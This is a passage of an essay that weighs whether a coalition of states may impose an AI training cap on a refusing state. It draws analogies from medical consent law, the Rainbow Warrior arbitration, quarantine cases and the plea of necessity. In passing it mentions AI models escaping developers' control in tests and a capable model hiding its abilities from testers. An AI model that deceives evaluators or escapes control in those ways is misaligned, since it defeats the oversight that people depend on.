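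Under the stricter approach, a coalition that could lawfully stop one dangerous training run could not cap all the others at the same time. Models that nobody has designed yet, like Murray's next pregnancy, may be dangerous, but the state can decide about them when the time comes.

Some courts have given surgeons more freedom. Under the North Carolina rule in *Kennedy v. Parrott*, according to LexPlug, a patient who agrees to a major internal operation generally authorises the surgeon to treat any disease found in the area of the incision, if sound professional judgment calls for it. Lytvynenko and colleagues report that a Paris court in 1923 excused a surgeon who removed a woman's uterus when she had agreed only to have it fixed in place. He had found cysts on both ovaries and thought it dangerous to stop.

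These rulings extend an agreement the patient had actually made, but the state in the training-cap example has made none. The rulings would be more useful to a coalition dealing with its own members. According to LexPlug's *Hoofnel v. Segal*, a patient who signs a clear form allowing any additional procedures that prove necessary is strongly presumed to have consented to them, even if she earlier said otherwise. Similarly, a treaty could authorise inspectors to order an emergency halt, and each state that ratified it would have agreed to such halts in advance.

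### Until the patient wakes

In *Re F* (1989), the House of Lords held that doctors could sterilise a 36-year-old woman whose mental disability left her unable to consent, if the operation was in her best interests. Lord Goff also set out when anyone may treat an adult without consent. He said that if an accident has left a patient temporarily unconscious, the surgeon should do "no more than is reasonably required" before the patient comes round. The patient can then make the longer-term decisions.

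This limit still allows some irreversible treatment. One of Lord Goff's examples is a surgeon who amputates the limb of an unconscious passenger to free him from a wrecked train. The surgeon may amputate because the operation can't be delayed, although the choice of an artificial limb can wait until the passenger is conscious.

Lord Goff allowed much more to be done for people who will be unable to consent for a long time or permanently. Someone caring for a stroke victim who can't communicate may arrange dental treatment or help the patient dress, because there is no point in waiting for an answer. This wider permission depends on how long the patient will be unable to decide, not on how long the illness will last. Diabetes usually lasts for life, but a doctor still needs a conscious diabetic's consent to treat it. A coalition therefore can't use Lord Goff's reasoning to justify imposing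 permanent protection just by arguing that AI will always be dangerous.

Lord Goff also traced the rule to ships' captains, who could act for an owner they could not reach for months. He noted that modern communications have overcome that difficulty. For the same reason, a coalition can hardly claim to be unable to reach a working government.

### Standards and liability

The judges in *Re F* disagreed about how much medical support an operation needs when the patient can't consent. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Neill required that most experts in the field would think it unreasonable not to offer the operation. Lord Donaldson did not go that far, but he thought opposition from a significant minority of doctors would count seriously against it. The House of Lords adopted the ordinary test for negligence, under which a doctor need only follow a practice that a responsible body of medical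 opinion accepts.

Whether the coalition passes would depend on the test chosen. Many respected researchers favour strict limits on AI training, so the coalition could probably find a responsible body of opinion on its side. But it would fail Neill's test, because experts are far from general agreement that a state would be unreasonable to go without this cap.

Lord Brandon, who sat with Lord Goff, preferred the easier test because a stricter one would sometimes deprive patients of treatment they could have chosen if they had been able to consent. That reason does not apply to a functioning state, which can get the cap at any time by agreeing to it. The coalition should therefore have to meet something closer to Neill's standard.

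Skill and good intentions don't protect a doctor who exceeds these limits. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a Minnesota patient agreed to surgery on her right ear, but the surgeon operated on the left one after finding it in worse condition. Nobody disputed his good faith, and the operation went well, but he still lost the case. Murray's doctor had to pay her $3,000, although Ruchi notes that the court awarded no punitive damages because he had meant well.

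States can owe money even for acts that international law permits. The International Law Commission gives the example of a government that must compensate an owner after lawfully taking property for a public purpose. It also says a state may have to restore the previous situation after a lawful activity ends. A coalition that stopped a training run in a real emergency might therefore have to pay for the interruption and return any equipment it seized.

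### The French officers on Hao

The closest case between states arose after French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour in July 1985, killing a photographer. New Zealand imprisoned two French officers, Major Alain Mafart and Captain Dominique Prieur, for manslaughter. Under a 1986 settlement, it handed them over to France, which promised to keep them for three years at a military base on Hao, a remote Pacific atoll. They could not leave for any reason unless both governments agreed.

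France took both of them home early. New Zealand brought the dispute to an arbitral tribunal, which ruled in 1990 that France could justify removing an officer without New Zealand's agreement only on three conditions:

1. The circumstances were exceptional and extremely urgent, and involved medical or other elementary considerations. New Zealand also had to recognise this promptly afterwards, or France had to demonstrate it clearly.
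2. France returned the officer to Hao as soon as the emergency was over.
3. France made a good-faith effort to obtain New Zealand's consent.

Mafart developed severe abdominal pains in December 1987. New Zealand wanted its own doctor to examine him on Hao, but France refused to let a New Zealand military aircraft land there and flew him to Paris. A New Zealand doctor examined him on arrival and agreed that he needed tests the base could not provide. A majority of the tribunal held that France had not broken its promise by removing him. But he was well enough to return by 12 February 1988, and France broke its promise by not sending him back then.

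Prieur's removal was unlawful from the beginning. In May 1988 France reported that she was pregnant, and New Zealand arranged to send a doctor. France then announced that her father was dying and flew her out before the doctor could see her. The tribunal held that France had not tried in good faith to get New Zealand's consent. France also never sent her back, although her father died less than two weeks later.

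The three years had run out by the time the tribunal made its award, and the majority did not order France to return either officer. The tribunal publicly declared that France had breached its obligations and recommended that it pay $2 million into a fund to promote friendship between the two countries.

Mafart's case shows that an emergency can excuse an act but not what follows from it. A coalition that lawfully stopped a run about to cause a disaster would still have to let the state resume work once the danger had passed. Prieur's case suggests that even a sympathetic reason does not excuse failing to ask for consent.

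The ruling gives less support to the claim that the coalition may act at all. France relied mainly on distress, a defence for officials who have no other reasonable way to save their own lives or the lives of people in their care. Mafart was a French officer in French custody, but the refusing state's population is not in the coalition's care. France also did not argue that New Zealand would have agreed if it had been able to answer. A coalition trying to prevent a general catastrophe would more naturally plead necessity.

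### A 90-day halt and a permanent licence

A coalition that took these limits seriously would design something much narrower than the training cap. For example, it might order a 90-day halt to one training run, give the state notice and its evidence, and ask independent scientists to review that evidence. It would promise compensation if the halt proved unjustified, and the order would lapse on a fixed date. By contrast, a permanent licensing regime would require every developer in the state to get the coalition's approval before training a large model.

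| Limit | 90-day halt | Permanent licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Only what cannot wait | Met if the run is about to start | Not met, because it covers runs that are years away |
| Only the condition behind the emergency | Met if the order covers only the suspect run | Not met, because it covers safe models too |
| Only until the state can decide | Met only if the state cannot answer sooner | Not met |
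| Professional standard | Could be met if the reviewers are independent and find strong expert support | Could be met in the same way |
| Liability afterwards | Met if compensation also covers losses from a justified halt | Could be met, but the losses continue indefinitely |

The halt fits the medical rule much better, but its length still needs a justification. Ninety days might be a fair time for a new government to take office, test the evidence and reply. A functioning government can ask for those 90 days itself, and if it refuses on the first day, the coalition can't say that it is still waiting for an answer. In the training-cap example, the state has already refused, so even this halt falls outside the rule.

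A coalition could also turn a temporary order into a permanent regime by renewing it every three months, much as France turned Mafart's medical trip into an early release. Each renewal should therefore require fresh evidence of an emergency, and the order should lapse automatically if the coalition can't provide it.

A 90-day halt does very little to prevent catastrophe, as someone who favours licensing could fairly object, since the state can restart the run on the ninety-first day. But emergency treatment often leaves the underlying illness untreated too. A transfusion keeps a patient with a bleeding ulcer alive without curing the ulcer, and once she is awake she is entitled to refuse the drugs that would cure it. If AI needs continuous supervision, an emergency power is the wrong legal basis for it, just as doctors need a guardian's consent, and cannot rely on the emergency exception,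 to treat the chronically ill patients discussed by the LSU Law Center.

### Whether the coalition resembles a doctor

Patients can accept the emergency exception partly because they can trust the doctors who use it. Lytvynenko and colleagues note that in 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada described the relationship between doctor and patient as fiduciary, meaning that it rests on trust and gives the doctor special duties towards the patient. The coalition has no such relationship with the refusing state. It is more like a competitor that would gain an advantage while that state recovered from the intervention.

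Governments have sometimes openly stated these motives. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The following month the American government restricted sales of advanced chips to China, citing their military uses. A Chinese official who later heard an American warning about catastrophic AI could reasonably wonder whether the warning served the same policy.

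Compensation could reduce the conflict of interest, but only if it were large enough. As an illustration, suppose the halt idles a data centre that cost $10 billion and will be useful for five years. If its value falls evenly over that time, 90 days of lost use are worth

$10 billion × 90 ÷ (5 × 365) ≈ $0.49 billion.

If the coalition's own companies gained $2 billion from their rival's delay, the coalition could pay full compensation of about $500 million and still come out about $1.5 billion ahead, even if the alarm was false. It would do better to halt comparable training runs in its own countries for the same 90 days, so that nobody gained a lead.

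Even people without a commercial motive can misjudge what is good for someone in their power. Lord Goff mentioned an American fear that carers might, "perhaps unwittingly", seek to sterilise patients for administrative convenience. He also cited an English case in which a highly qualified doctor and a caring mother had wanted to sterilise a girl who turned out not to need it. He therefore thought that doctors should in practice seek a judge's opinion first, at a hearing where somebody independent represented the patient, although the House of Lords did not make a court's approval compulsory. Lord Griffiths would have made the operation unlawful without the High Court's consent.

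Lord Goff also rejected a proposal that judges should approve an operation whenever a second, independent specialist supported it. He thought that experts deserve great respect but that a court has to weigh their opinions for itself. By that standard, scientific reviewers would not be enough for a 90-day halt, and the state should also be able to put its case to a body with the power to end the halt.

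No such body has authority over the coalition. The United Nations Security Council could order a halt, but the United States and China, as permanent members, could each veto any resolution restraining their coalition. The coalition could partly address this by agreeing in advance to obey an arbitral tribunal that includes members chosen by the refusing state. France and New Zealand had provided for arbitration in their settlement before their dispute over the officers. A coalition that is confident in its evidence should be willing to make a similar promise, and the state would have good reason to doubt a coalition that was unwilling.

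Under Lord Goff's rule against "officious" intervention, nobody may rely on necessity if a more appropriate person is available and willing to act. If a neutral group of countries with no large AI companies were able and willing to carry out the halt, the coalition would have to leave it to them.

### Approval after the act

The coalition may reply that all this will matter less once the danger has passed and the state is grateful. In *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents who restrict a child are wagering that the child will later recognise the wisdom of it. The coalition might see the cap as the same kind of wager. But the state, unlike the child, is already competent to decide, and the coalition, unlike most parents, may be competing for customers with the party it restricts.

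Under Swiss criminal law, a bet on the owner's later consent cannot succeed, because consent must exist by the time of the act. Thommen finds it convincing that unexpressed approval is enough, so if the owner of a bicycle secretly hoped that somebody would take it, taking it would not be a completed theft. Someone who took it without knowing this could still be guilty of attempted theft.

Governments, too, sometimes privately welcome what they publicly oppose. Officials who fear their own AI industry might be relieved if foreigners imposed a cap that they dared not propose at home. On Thommen's view, such private relief would count as consent in a person. International law rightly requires a state to express its consent, because otherwise the coalition could claim to know what the officials secretly wanted and dismiss their public denials.

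Approval can also come from the wrong person. In *Caron c. Gagnon*, a 1930 Quebec case, a surgeon removed a 20-year-old woman's ovaries during an operation for appendicitis. According to the surgeon, her husband told him he had done right, paid him, and asked him not to tell her. The husband later sued because the couple could not have children. The court dismissed the claim, largely because it accepted the surgeon's judgment that the operation was necessary. The husband's approval could not show that his wife approved, since she did not yet know what had happened. The coalition would face the same problem if it relied on praise from a government it had helped into office or from companies that profited from the cap.

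An intervention can cause people to approve of it later. A state that has been under foreign inspection for twenty years may have lost its AI industry, and the people who would have objected may have left or changed careers. The remaining officials might sincerely endorse the cap, but their endorsement would be poor evidence of what the state would have chosen at the start.

Later endorsement can still lead a state to waive its claim for compensation, and it gives the coalition some evidence that its prediction was right. The *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal gave some legal weight to a narrower kind of later agreement when it asked whether New Zealand had promptly recognised the emergency. New Zealand's doctor could confirm that Mafart had needed tests without approving of how France had removed him. The refusing state's scientists might similarly examine a halted model and confirm that it had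 been about to escape control.

If the state's parliament votes at the end of the 90 days to keep the training run shut down, the coalition has the state's consent from that day on, but it still has to justify the 90 days before the vote.

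## Preventing harm to others without relying on consent

The coalition could defend those 90 days by arguing that the training run threatened people in other countries, and that nobody needs a man's consent to stop him endangering his neighbours. It would not need to mention what the state would have wanted.

### Who bears the risk

When a doctor transfuses an unconscious patient, the person who will die without the blood is also the one who has the right to refuse it and who benefits if it works. In a dangerous AI project, the state has the legal right to decide what happens in its data centres, but a catastrophe could kill people everywhere. If the state has 50 million people and the catastrophe would kill all eight billion of us, even a unanimous national vote for the training run would come from only one in 160 of the people at risk.

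The cap would give everyone some protection, but much of the burden would fall on the state's companies and on patients worldwide who are waiting for medicines that AI might help find.

How much the state's consent matters depends on whom its project endangers.

| Whom the state endangers | Example | Could its consent settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Only itself | An AI system runs its power grid and might fail in winter | Yes, so overriding its refusal would be paternalism |
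| Only others | It uses AI to design a pathogen after vaccinating its own people | No, because other people would suffer the harm |
| Both | A training run might produce a system that nobody can control | Only for the risk to its own people |

The power grid case is the closest to a patient's decision about her own body, although some citizens may object to the risk their government takes with their lives. Presumed consent is irrelevant in the pathogen case, just as a police officer who takes a gun from a man threatening a crowd doesn't ask whether the man would agree if he were calmer.

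Most of the AI catastrophes that people fear would endanger both the state's own people and foreigners, so the coalition can argue that it is protecting either group. If the argument about foreigners succeeds, the coalition doesn't need the other one. Both arguments fail if the danger is not serious.

Stopping someone from harming others is different from making him help them. In 1978 Robert McFall, who was dying of a bone-marrow disease, asked a Pennsylvania court to order his cousin David Shimp to donate marrow. The judge thought Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but would not order the donation, and McFall died soon afterwards. Shimp had not caused the illness. A state whose training runs may kill people is closer to someone threatening others with a gun, so the coalition can ask it to stop without asking for the kind of sacrifice McFall wanted from Shimp. If the coalition also demanded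 the state's best scientists for a joint safety project, it would be asking for that kind of sacrifice.

### Quarantine and compulsory vaccination

Public health officials have long restrained people to protect others. The leading U.S. ruling is the Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). In February 1902, smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, and the city's board of health ordered vaccination for everyone who had not been successfully vaccinated in the previous five years. A Massachusetts statute let local boards do this when they thought it necessary for public health, and set a $5 fine for adults who refused.

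Henning Jacobson, a Lutheran pastor, turned down a free vaccination. He said a childhood vaccination had made him suffer for a long time and that his son had also reacted badly to one. The trial judge excluded all the evidence he offered about the dangers of vaccination, and the jury convicted him.

The Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two. Justice Harlan appealed to self-defence, writing that "a community has the right to protect itself against an epidemic". He did not claim that Jacobson would have agreed if he had understood smallpox better. He also pointed to quarantine, under which officials may hold an apparently healthy American on board a ship that has had cholera or yellow fever until an inspection shows that the disease will not spread.

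Jacobson disputed the science, as the refusing state does. Harlan replied that the legislature must have known some doctors rejected vaccination, and had to choose between competing medical theories. He said judges should step in only if a health law had no real connection with public health or plainly violated a constitutional right. A coalition could take this to mean that it need not convince every sceptic before acting.

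But Harlan was deferring to the legislature that governed Jacobson. He stressed that Jacobson had chosen to remain in Cambridge and enjoyed its government's protection. The court's summary of the ruling also limits the power to matters within a state's territory that don't affect people in other states. The coalition does not govern the refusing state. If judges applied Harlan's deference between countries, it would protect the refusing state's legislature, which has also chosen between disputed theories.

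Harlan had better evidence about smallpox vaccination than anyone has about AI catastrophe. He quoted figures from an outbreak in the German town of Chemnitz in 1870 and 1871, when smallpox infected 1.8% of vaccinated residents and 46% of unvaccinated ones. Nobody can make a similar comparison of outcomes with and without training caps.

Harlan also wrote that courts would have to intervene if officials used the power too arbitrarily or went too far beyond what public safety required. He thought it would be cruel to vaccinate an adult whose health made it dangerous, and he doubted that the statute covered such a person. The court was reviewing a fine, and Jacobson's lawyer said that no American state vaccinated people by force. The ruling therefore supports economic penalties more than it supports sabotaging a data centre.

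Officials have abused powers like these. In 1900 San Francisco quarantined its Chinatown over suspected plague, and a federal court ended the quarantine because officials were enforcing it only against Chinese residents. In an earlier case that Harlan cited, the Supreme Court struck down a Missouri law that kept out Texas cattle for eight months of the year, whether or not they were diseased. And in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court relied on *Jacobson* to let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, whom officials had labelled feeble-minded. A coalition that capped a rival's training runs but exempted its own would invite comparison with San Francisco's quarantine, even if the danger were real.

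### Duties not to harm other countries

International law also has rules about endangering neighbouring states. In the early twentieth century, a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted over the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation. In 1941 it also limited the smelter's emissions and required that they be monitored with instruments. It held that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury.

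The Trail Smelter arbitration is probably the closest precedent for the training cap, since an outside body limited an industry in one country to protect people in another. But Canada had agreed by treaty to let the tribunal decide, and the fumes had already done damage that experts could inspect.

States also have a duty to prevent such harm. According to Mondaq's *The ICJ and the Climate Crisis*, the International Court of Justice found in a July 2025 advisory opinion that customary law requires states to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, regardless of any further duties under climate treaties. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* reports that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole. The opinion was about greenhouse gases, whose effects scientists have measured for decades, so it can't show that a particular AI project breaches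 the same duty.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which underlies the Rio Declaration's rule on scientific uncertainty. They accept that there is no scientific consensus about the danger.

A line of European rulings requires a state to protect someone's life only if it knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk". This is an obstacle for Druzin and colleagues, who reply that human rights bodies have since gone further. The UN Human Rights Committee has considered threats from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must regulate dangerous activities, such as waste sites and reservoirs near people's homes, even while the threat to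 life is only potential. A state can also be responsible when activities on its territory threaten lives abroad.

If this argument is right, the refusing state may be breaking the law by leaving its AI companies unregulated, and so may any coalition member that does the same. But nothing in the article entitles one group of states to write the rules for another. It leaves open what form regulation should take, and each state could fulfil the duty with its own safety rules.

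A breach would, however, allow injured states to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the offender comply. For example, they could suspend a trade agreement after asking the offender to stop and offering to negotiate. Under the International Law Commission's articles, countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force, so they would suit the economic part of the coalition's plan. But if a tribunal later decided that the refusing state had broken no rule, the coalition's countermeasures would have been unlawful from the start.

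### The plea of necessity

A coalition that can't prove a breach by the other state could instead plead necessity, conceding that it is violating an obligation of its own. The plea doesn't require the other state to have done anything wrong, but the coalition must meet all the strict conditions in Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles.

Britain's response to the *Torrey Canyon* disaster is a strong case for preventing harm to others without relying on consent. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and spilled oil that threatened the coast. The oil was already visible, so the British government didn't need a forecast to know it was there. After other methods had failed, the government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification, but no state protested, and governments later agreed on a treaty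 for such emergencies.

The coalition could easily show that the cap protects an essential interest, because the plea covers the existence of a state and its people, and the interests of the international community as a whole.

It would have more trouble meeting the requirement of a grave and imminent peril. The Danube ruling applies here too, although the commission allows a state to plead necessity despite some scientific disagreement and uncertainty about the future, provided that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Evidence that a state's new model had repeatedly escaped its developers' control in tests might be enough to justify stopping it, but general predictions about unbuilt models would not be.

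The cap would also have to be the only way to avert the peril. The plea fails if any other lawful method is available, including cooperation with other states, even if it is more expensive or less convenient. The coalition could offer to compensate the state for lost growth, share the benefits of its own AI, or accept neutral inspectors. If any of these might work, the coalition can't say it had no alternative.

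Russia came closer to meeting this condition in 1893, when hunters threatened to wipe out a population of fur seals on the high seas. With the hunting season about to begin, Russia banned sealing in part of the area, described the ban as provisional, and offered to negotiate a longer-term agreement with Britain. A coalition could defend a short halt in the same way, but a permanent cap would go well beyond what was strictly necessary.

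The act also may not seriously impair an essential interest of the state subjected to it. The coalition can't rely on its own view of which interest matters more, because Article 25 calls for a reasonable assessment of both. If the peril were established, survival would surely outweigh economic growth. The comparison would be harder if the cap left the state defenceless against military AI that coalition members kept developing. An equal cap on everyone would avoid that problem.

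No state may plead necessity for violating a peremptory norm, one of the few rules that states can never set aside. The ban on aggression is such a norm, so the plea could not excuse an act of aggression against the refusing state. This could rule out bombing its data centres. The commission's classic example of abuse of the plea is Germany's invasion of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, which the German chancellor defended by saying that necessity knows no law.

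Finally, a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger, a rule that would have defeated Hungary's plea. Coalition members whose companies led the race to build powerful AI, or sold the refusing state its chips, may well have contributed that much. A member with no AI industry might still qualify, since the rule applies to the state making the plea, but the members with the most power to enforce the cap would be the least able to plead necessity for it.

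Even a successful plea would excuse only the coalition's own breach. It might therefore cover a single act of prevention, but it would not oblige the refusing state to keep its training runs below the coalition's limit. The coalition might also still have to pay for the losses it caused.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

Under all these legal grounds, the coalition has to defend its own actions. The strongest case for imposing rules starts from the fact that the people who build dangerous AI haven't asked for consent from the people they put at risk either.

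The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a bridge that is starting to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström complains that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has by contrast asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might endanger.

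Other critics make the same complaint. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of releasing AI "without our permission or consent". Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, has described a company co-founder who would accept a 20% chance of human extinction for an 80% chance of utopia. According to *Where is the safety net?*, Harris objected that "we did not consent for six people to make that decision". The co-founder is unnamed, so the story is hard to check.

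Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that in September researchers at Anthropic publicly acknowledged some chance of AI killing off humanity within a decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger".

These critics direct their argument at companies and do not defend a coalition that coerces a foreign state. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States first and binding international agreements soon afterwards. But the argument can be extended to a state that lets dangerous projects go ahead.

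1. A state that allows dangerous training exposes people in other countries to a risk of death without their agreement.
2. If nobody restrains the state, this exposure will continue.
3. If the coalition imposes a cap, the state will lose some of its freedom without its agreement.
4. So whatever the coalition does, somebody will bear a burden they did not agree to.
5. A serious risk of death is a much heavier burden than a limit on computing power.
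6. Therefore the state's lack of consent is not enough to show that the coalition must leave it alone.

This argument is much better than the one from presumed consent because nobody has to guess what the state would have wanted, and the state's refusal doesn't defeat any of the premises. It also explains why waiting isn't neutral. A coalition that respects the state's refusal leaves billions of people exposed to whatever risk the training carries, whereas a doctor who respects Malette's card puts nobody else in danger.

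This conclusion removes one objection to the cap, but it doesn't show that this coalition may enforce the cap. Suppose two neighbours both keep explosives in their cellars. Each endangers the other without consent and has a fair complaint, but neither may raid the other's cellar while keeping explosives in his own. A coalition whose members continue their own dangerous training is in much the same position.

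Even some people who reject the predictions of catastrophe want someone to intervene. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Newport objects to AI company employees who seem willing to risk disaster for the sake of their vision. A man who points a gun at someone and pulls the trigger, believing it is loaded, acts terribly even if it turns out to be empty. Such recklessness may be a good reason for a government to supervise its own companies, but it is a poor reason to coerce the refusing state, because that state's officials don't believe the danger is real. The charge of recklessness applies more to coalition members if they say the danger is real and keep building AI.

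### Consent to every risk

The argument seems to assume that it is wrong to expose people to a risk they haven't accepted. Taken literally, that would forbid almost everything, since anyone who drives to work slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. Häggström adds that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war.

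Häggström reports a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone may veto a risk, no large engineering project can go ahead, but if people have no veto, they can't opt out, so it is misleading to call the arrangement informed consent. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit projects that affect whole societies. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. But an election in the refusing state would leave out nearly all the people at risk, and there is no world election.

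The coalition faces this problem too. The cap might delay medicines or provoke a war, and the people exposed to those risks haven't agreed to them either.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considers allowing people to impose risks as long as they compensate anyone they harm, but he recognizes that everyone would then fear injuries that money can't make up for. He also thinks that people who ban a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. If they forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, they should make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis, because driving is an important part of ordinary life and other people still do it. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers.

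On this view, coalition members that keep training large models while forbidding the state to do so are like the drivers and owe the state compensation. If they also stop because they regard all such training as a gamble with other people's lives, the cap is more like a ban on Russian roulette.

David McCarthy argues in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997) that people do have a right not to have others impose risks on them, but that the right can give way. A careful driver infringes it slightly and permissibly. The person who imposes a risk may still owe something to those who bear it. After an extinction there would be nobody left to pay, so a developer would have to pay in advance. Suppose a training run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, and that $1,000 is a fair price for bearing that risk, which values a life at $1 million. The bill would be

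8 billion × $1,000 = $8 trillion,

which is far more than any company could pay. If the chance were one in a billion, the price at the same value per life would be a tenth of a cent each, or $8 million for the whole world. A large company could afford that.

Hansson proposes his own solution in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003): people's right not to be put at risk can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly everyone benefits from the roads. A farmer in a country with no AI industry would be fully exposed to a catastrophe but might gain little from a foreign company's success. By the same test, a cap is easier to justify if it applies equally to coalition members and they share its costs.

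One option is to set a single limit on acceptable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction for the sake of advanced AI, but he can accept that risk only for himself. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to every new model. If each of *n* models carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.98^*n*, which falls below one half at the thirty-fifth model.

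### Evidence, proportion and a hearing

Each of these solutions permits small risks and forbids at least some large ones, so somebody has to estimate the risk. A competent patient who doubts her diagnosis can refuse surgery, even if she is wrong. When other people are in danger, a state can't veto intervention just by doubting the risk, but its doubts weaken the case for restraining it to the extent that they are well founded.

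The coalition therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on its own claims. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international experts, is a more independent source than a rival government. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave five of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. According to the study, many risk frameworks would treat that level as intolerable over five years.

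According to the study, biases may also have inflated some of the judgments, and the judgments agree with forecasting platforms only to within an order of magnitude. One group might therefore put a danger at 10% and another at 1%. The figures cover AI development in general, so they can't show that one state's next training run is dangerous.

Häggström thinks developers should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. He argues that current tests can't show this, partly because a capable model might hide its abilities from the testers. A government can require such proof from its own companies, just as it makes drug companies test their medicines. Between states, however, a coalition that pleads necessity has to prove the peril. It may be unable to show that a model is dangerous even when the developers can't show that it is safe.

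The precautionary principle is meant for such a situation. Druzin and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who criticizes stronger versions of the principle but accepts precaution against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He also wants governments to choose the cheapest methods that reduce the danger. Critics have long accused governments of using precaution to disguise trade protection, and the refusing state already accuses the coalition of this.

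If calculations of expected deaths could replace good evidence, they would justify far too much intervention between states. Häggström gives such calculations serious weight but doesn't think they are decisive on their own. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and almost any government could find an expert who put the danger from a rival's laboratories at one in a million. The refusing state could use the same figure to demand access for its own inspectors to the coalition's data centres.

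The weaker the evidence, the milder the coalition's measures should be. It needs little proof to publish a warning or to stop selling chips it was never obliged to sell. It needs proof of a breach before it suspends a treaty as a countermeasure, and much stronger proof of an approaching disaster before it disables a data centre. Its measures should also cover only activities that endanger other countries, because preventing harm to others is no reason to stop the state from risking its own power grid.

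The refusing state should also have a hearing before someone other than the coalition, which the coalition's plan does not provide. Jacobson complained that the board of health had decided about him without a hearing. He did at least get a trial and two appeals, although the trial judge refused to hear his evidence. Canada could dispute the evidence about the smelter before a tribunal it had helped to create.

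A hearing could also correct a cap that was too broad. Harlan left open an exemption for adults who could show that vaccination would seriously harm them, but Jacobson had not offered to prove that he was unfit for it in 1902. A fair cap would likewise allow the state's scientists to try to show that a particular run above the limit was safe.
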